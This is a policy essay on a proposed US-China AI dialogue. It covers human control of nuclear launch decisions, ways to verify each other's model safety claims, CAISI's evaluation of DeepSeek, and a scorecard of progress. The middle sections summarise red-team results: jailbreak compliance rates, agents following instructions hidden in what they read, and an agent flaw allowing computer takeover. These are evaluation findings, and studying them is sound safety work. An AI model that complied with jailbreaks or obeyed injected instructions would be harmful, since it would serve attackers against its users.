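According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao proposes that other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, join the principle agreed in Lima, and that the United Nations take it up. Sun also suggests that Washington and Beijing develop it into detailed methods of assessing and controlling risk. Cai Cuihong lists red lines for AI in nuclear command among the subjects for cooperation.

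Britain and France would find it easy to join because they made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia's signature would matter most because Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A few officers in a bunker reportedly still had to act before the orders could go out.

Trump, Xi and Putin had an obvious opportunity to affirm human control of nuclear launch decisions in Shenzhen, where they issued a joint declaration on the day Trump and Xi discussed AI. The declaration's sentences on nuclear weapons, as quoted by Croucher, repeat the old formula about nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but do not mention AI. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, The Korea Times reported. If the three countries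 ever hold the dialogue, human control of launch decisions would be a modest first item, since two of them have already accepted it.

The United States and China both declined to join a multilateral declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate still used the summit to explain China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. Both governments seem more willing to endorse human control in their own words than in a text drafted by others.

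Extending the statement to other functions would be harder but more useful. For warning systems, the two governments could declare that no automated alert will start preparations for a nuclear launch until a person has checked it against a separate source. For AI systems that advise commanders, they could promise that the commander will always see the evidence behind a recommendation and have the authority to reject it. For conventional forces, they could start by requiring a named officer to approve each target in any attack on nuclear bases and command posts.

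Beijing may object to the proposal on warning systems, since details of how long it takes to confirm an attack could help an enemy plan one. A rule that left out times and system names would reveal less. Each side could also describe in general terms how it trains officers to question a warning. The other side could not confirm the description, but experienced officers might notice if it made no sense.

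### What testers can check

Each side can check the other's claims about an open-weight model by downloading the model and repeating the test. The two sides can first compare hashes, short codes calculated from the model's files, to make sure they have the same version. Changing even one number in a file produces a different hash.

Neither team has to repeat everything. Imagine that one government shares 40 results, of which 4 are false, and the other picks 10 at random to repeat. The chance that all 10 are honest is

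(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so the spot check has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one false result. A government that wants to be believed has good reason not to risk that. But the deterrent works only if the recipient can test all 40 models. A dishonest sender would put the false results among the models nobody else can reach.

Many of those are American, and their developers have cut off most official access from China. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Chinese researchers can still download American open-weight models and read published results, and some reach the closed models through intermediaries. A government delegation could hardly rely on an intermediary, who might substitute a cheaper model or cut off the account halfway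 through a test.

Open weights are also limited as evidence because they do not show how a developer trained the model, what it has kept back, or what filters it adds when it runs the model as a service. Some Chinese companies also keep their strongest models closed, so American testers can examine only part of China's industry closely.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three of the company's models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks covered ability, cost, security and political content, and included both public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

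CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. When testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

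Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, accused the government of demonising DeepSeek. He said the government had found no backdoor and no sign that the downloaded models sent data to China.

Hartford's point is fair but limited. A weakness that lets strangers misuse a model is a safety problem, but it does not show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government intended harm. The report also mixed safety with competition. Its price comparison is useful to American companies, and its test for political narratives follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A Chinese official could reasonably read the report as mainly an advertisement, with some material on safety.

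A technical objection matters more for the dialogue. DeepSeek's models are open, so testers can run them without any added safeguards. Testers usually reach a closed model through its developer's service, which may block some requests before they get to the model. The gap between 94 and 8 percent may partly reflect this difference. In a paper in *Nature* that same month, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 as moderate on its own and better with the company's risk-control system. Both descriptions could be accurate. But a criminal who downloads the model can run it without that system, so CAISI was right to test it that way.

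CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why the details of a test matter. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, so a team that tested it in only one language would have missed the difference.

CAISI did not arrange these evaluations with a Chinese team, so they were not an exchange, and outsiders cannot repeat the whole study because some of its tests are private. The dialogue could improve on them with little effort. Before the next evaluation, CAISI could give Chinese testers the settings for its public benchmarks and let them run the same model. It could then publish their explanation of any difference in results beside its own.

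### Partial checks on closed models

For closed models, Chinese officials must start with the safety reports that American developers publish. A report is a company's account of its own product, but it commits the company to specific figures. Readers can compare it with the report on the previous model and ask why a test was dropped or a threshold changed. If users later find a serious weakness in something the report described as safe, the weakness is evidence about the company's methods as well as the model.

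Outside evaluators can check developers' claims. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day of the report. This is better evidence than a company's general assurance, because the tester was looking for failures and found some. But developers usually decide which outsiders get access and on what conditions, and Beijing has little reason to treat CAISI, an American government body, as neutral.

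An evaluator from a third country might be more acceptable. Singapore's AI safety institute, which has experience with joint tests, could test one closed American model and one closed Chinese model on the same public tasks and give both delegations the same short report. The companies would have to consent, and each government would want to know who paid for the work.

A simpler arrangement would keep the model with the American company. The Chinese team could choose 50 tasks at random from a public pool, and the company could run them and return the full records of what its model did. The Chinese team could check the scoring but would have to trust that the company had used the model it named. The tasks should not include anything useful for building a weapon. American testers could ask Chinese companies with closed models to do the same.

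Neither method would help with a model that a company uses internally but has not released, or show whether a company follows its published safety rules. For claims about either, the delegations can only ask detailed questions and see whether the answers stay consistent from one session to the next.

### A scorecard for the dialogue

Five signs would show whether the AI dialogue is producing results. Each has to be specific enough that officials cannot meet it just by issuing a press release.

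| Sign | What counts | Public record, May 2024 to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | An official session on AI, apart from the presidents' own talks | Two: Geneva in May 2024 and New York in September 2026 |
| Documents exchanged | One side gives the other a test method, list of risks or incident form | None |
| A test repeated | One side reruns the other's test and both compare the results | None |
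| An alert answered | A real or practice alert gets an acknowledgement through the agreed channel | None |
| A practice changed | An agency or company changes what it does because of the exchange | None that anyone has shown |

Two sessions in almost 31 months is a poor record, and the second was part of a trade negotiation. The governments may have held other sessions or exchanged papers without announcing it. A congressional committee could ask for a confidential briefing on all five signs, which would be fairer to the officials than judging them on the public record alone.

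Some events come close to counting as confidence-building measures. CAISI tested Chinese models, but it did so on its own. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks did not come out of an official exchange. The Lima statement affirmed a policy the United States already had, and neither government has described changing its forces as a result.

The incident channel gets no credit yet because the two countries were still establishing it, as Bessent said in his November speech, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An answered practice alert should count, since a lack of real alerts could simply mean there was nothing to report, which would be good news.

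Some signs are more informative than others. Governments can easily add meetings or exchange documents they have already published. A repeated test is harder to stage, especially if the two teams have to explain a difference in their scores. A changed practice would be the strongest sign but also the hardest to trace, because a company that improves its safeguards after a session might have done so anyway. Officials could help by recording each side's practice before the first exchange and again a year later.

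The test is probably the easiest missing item to supply. A Chinese laboratory could now rerun the public part of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation on models it can download in China. The rerun would count as the missing test once the laboratory and CAISI had compared their results.
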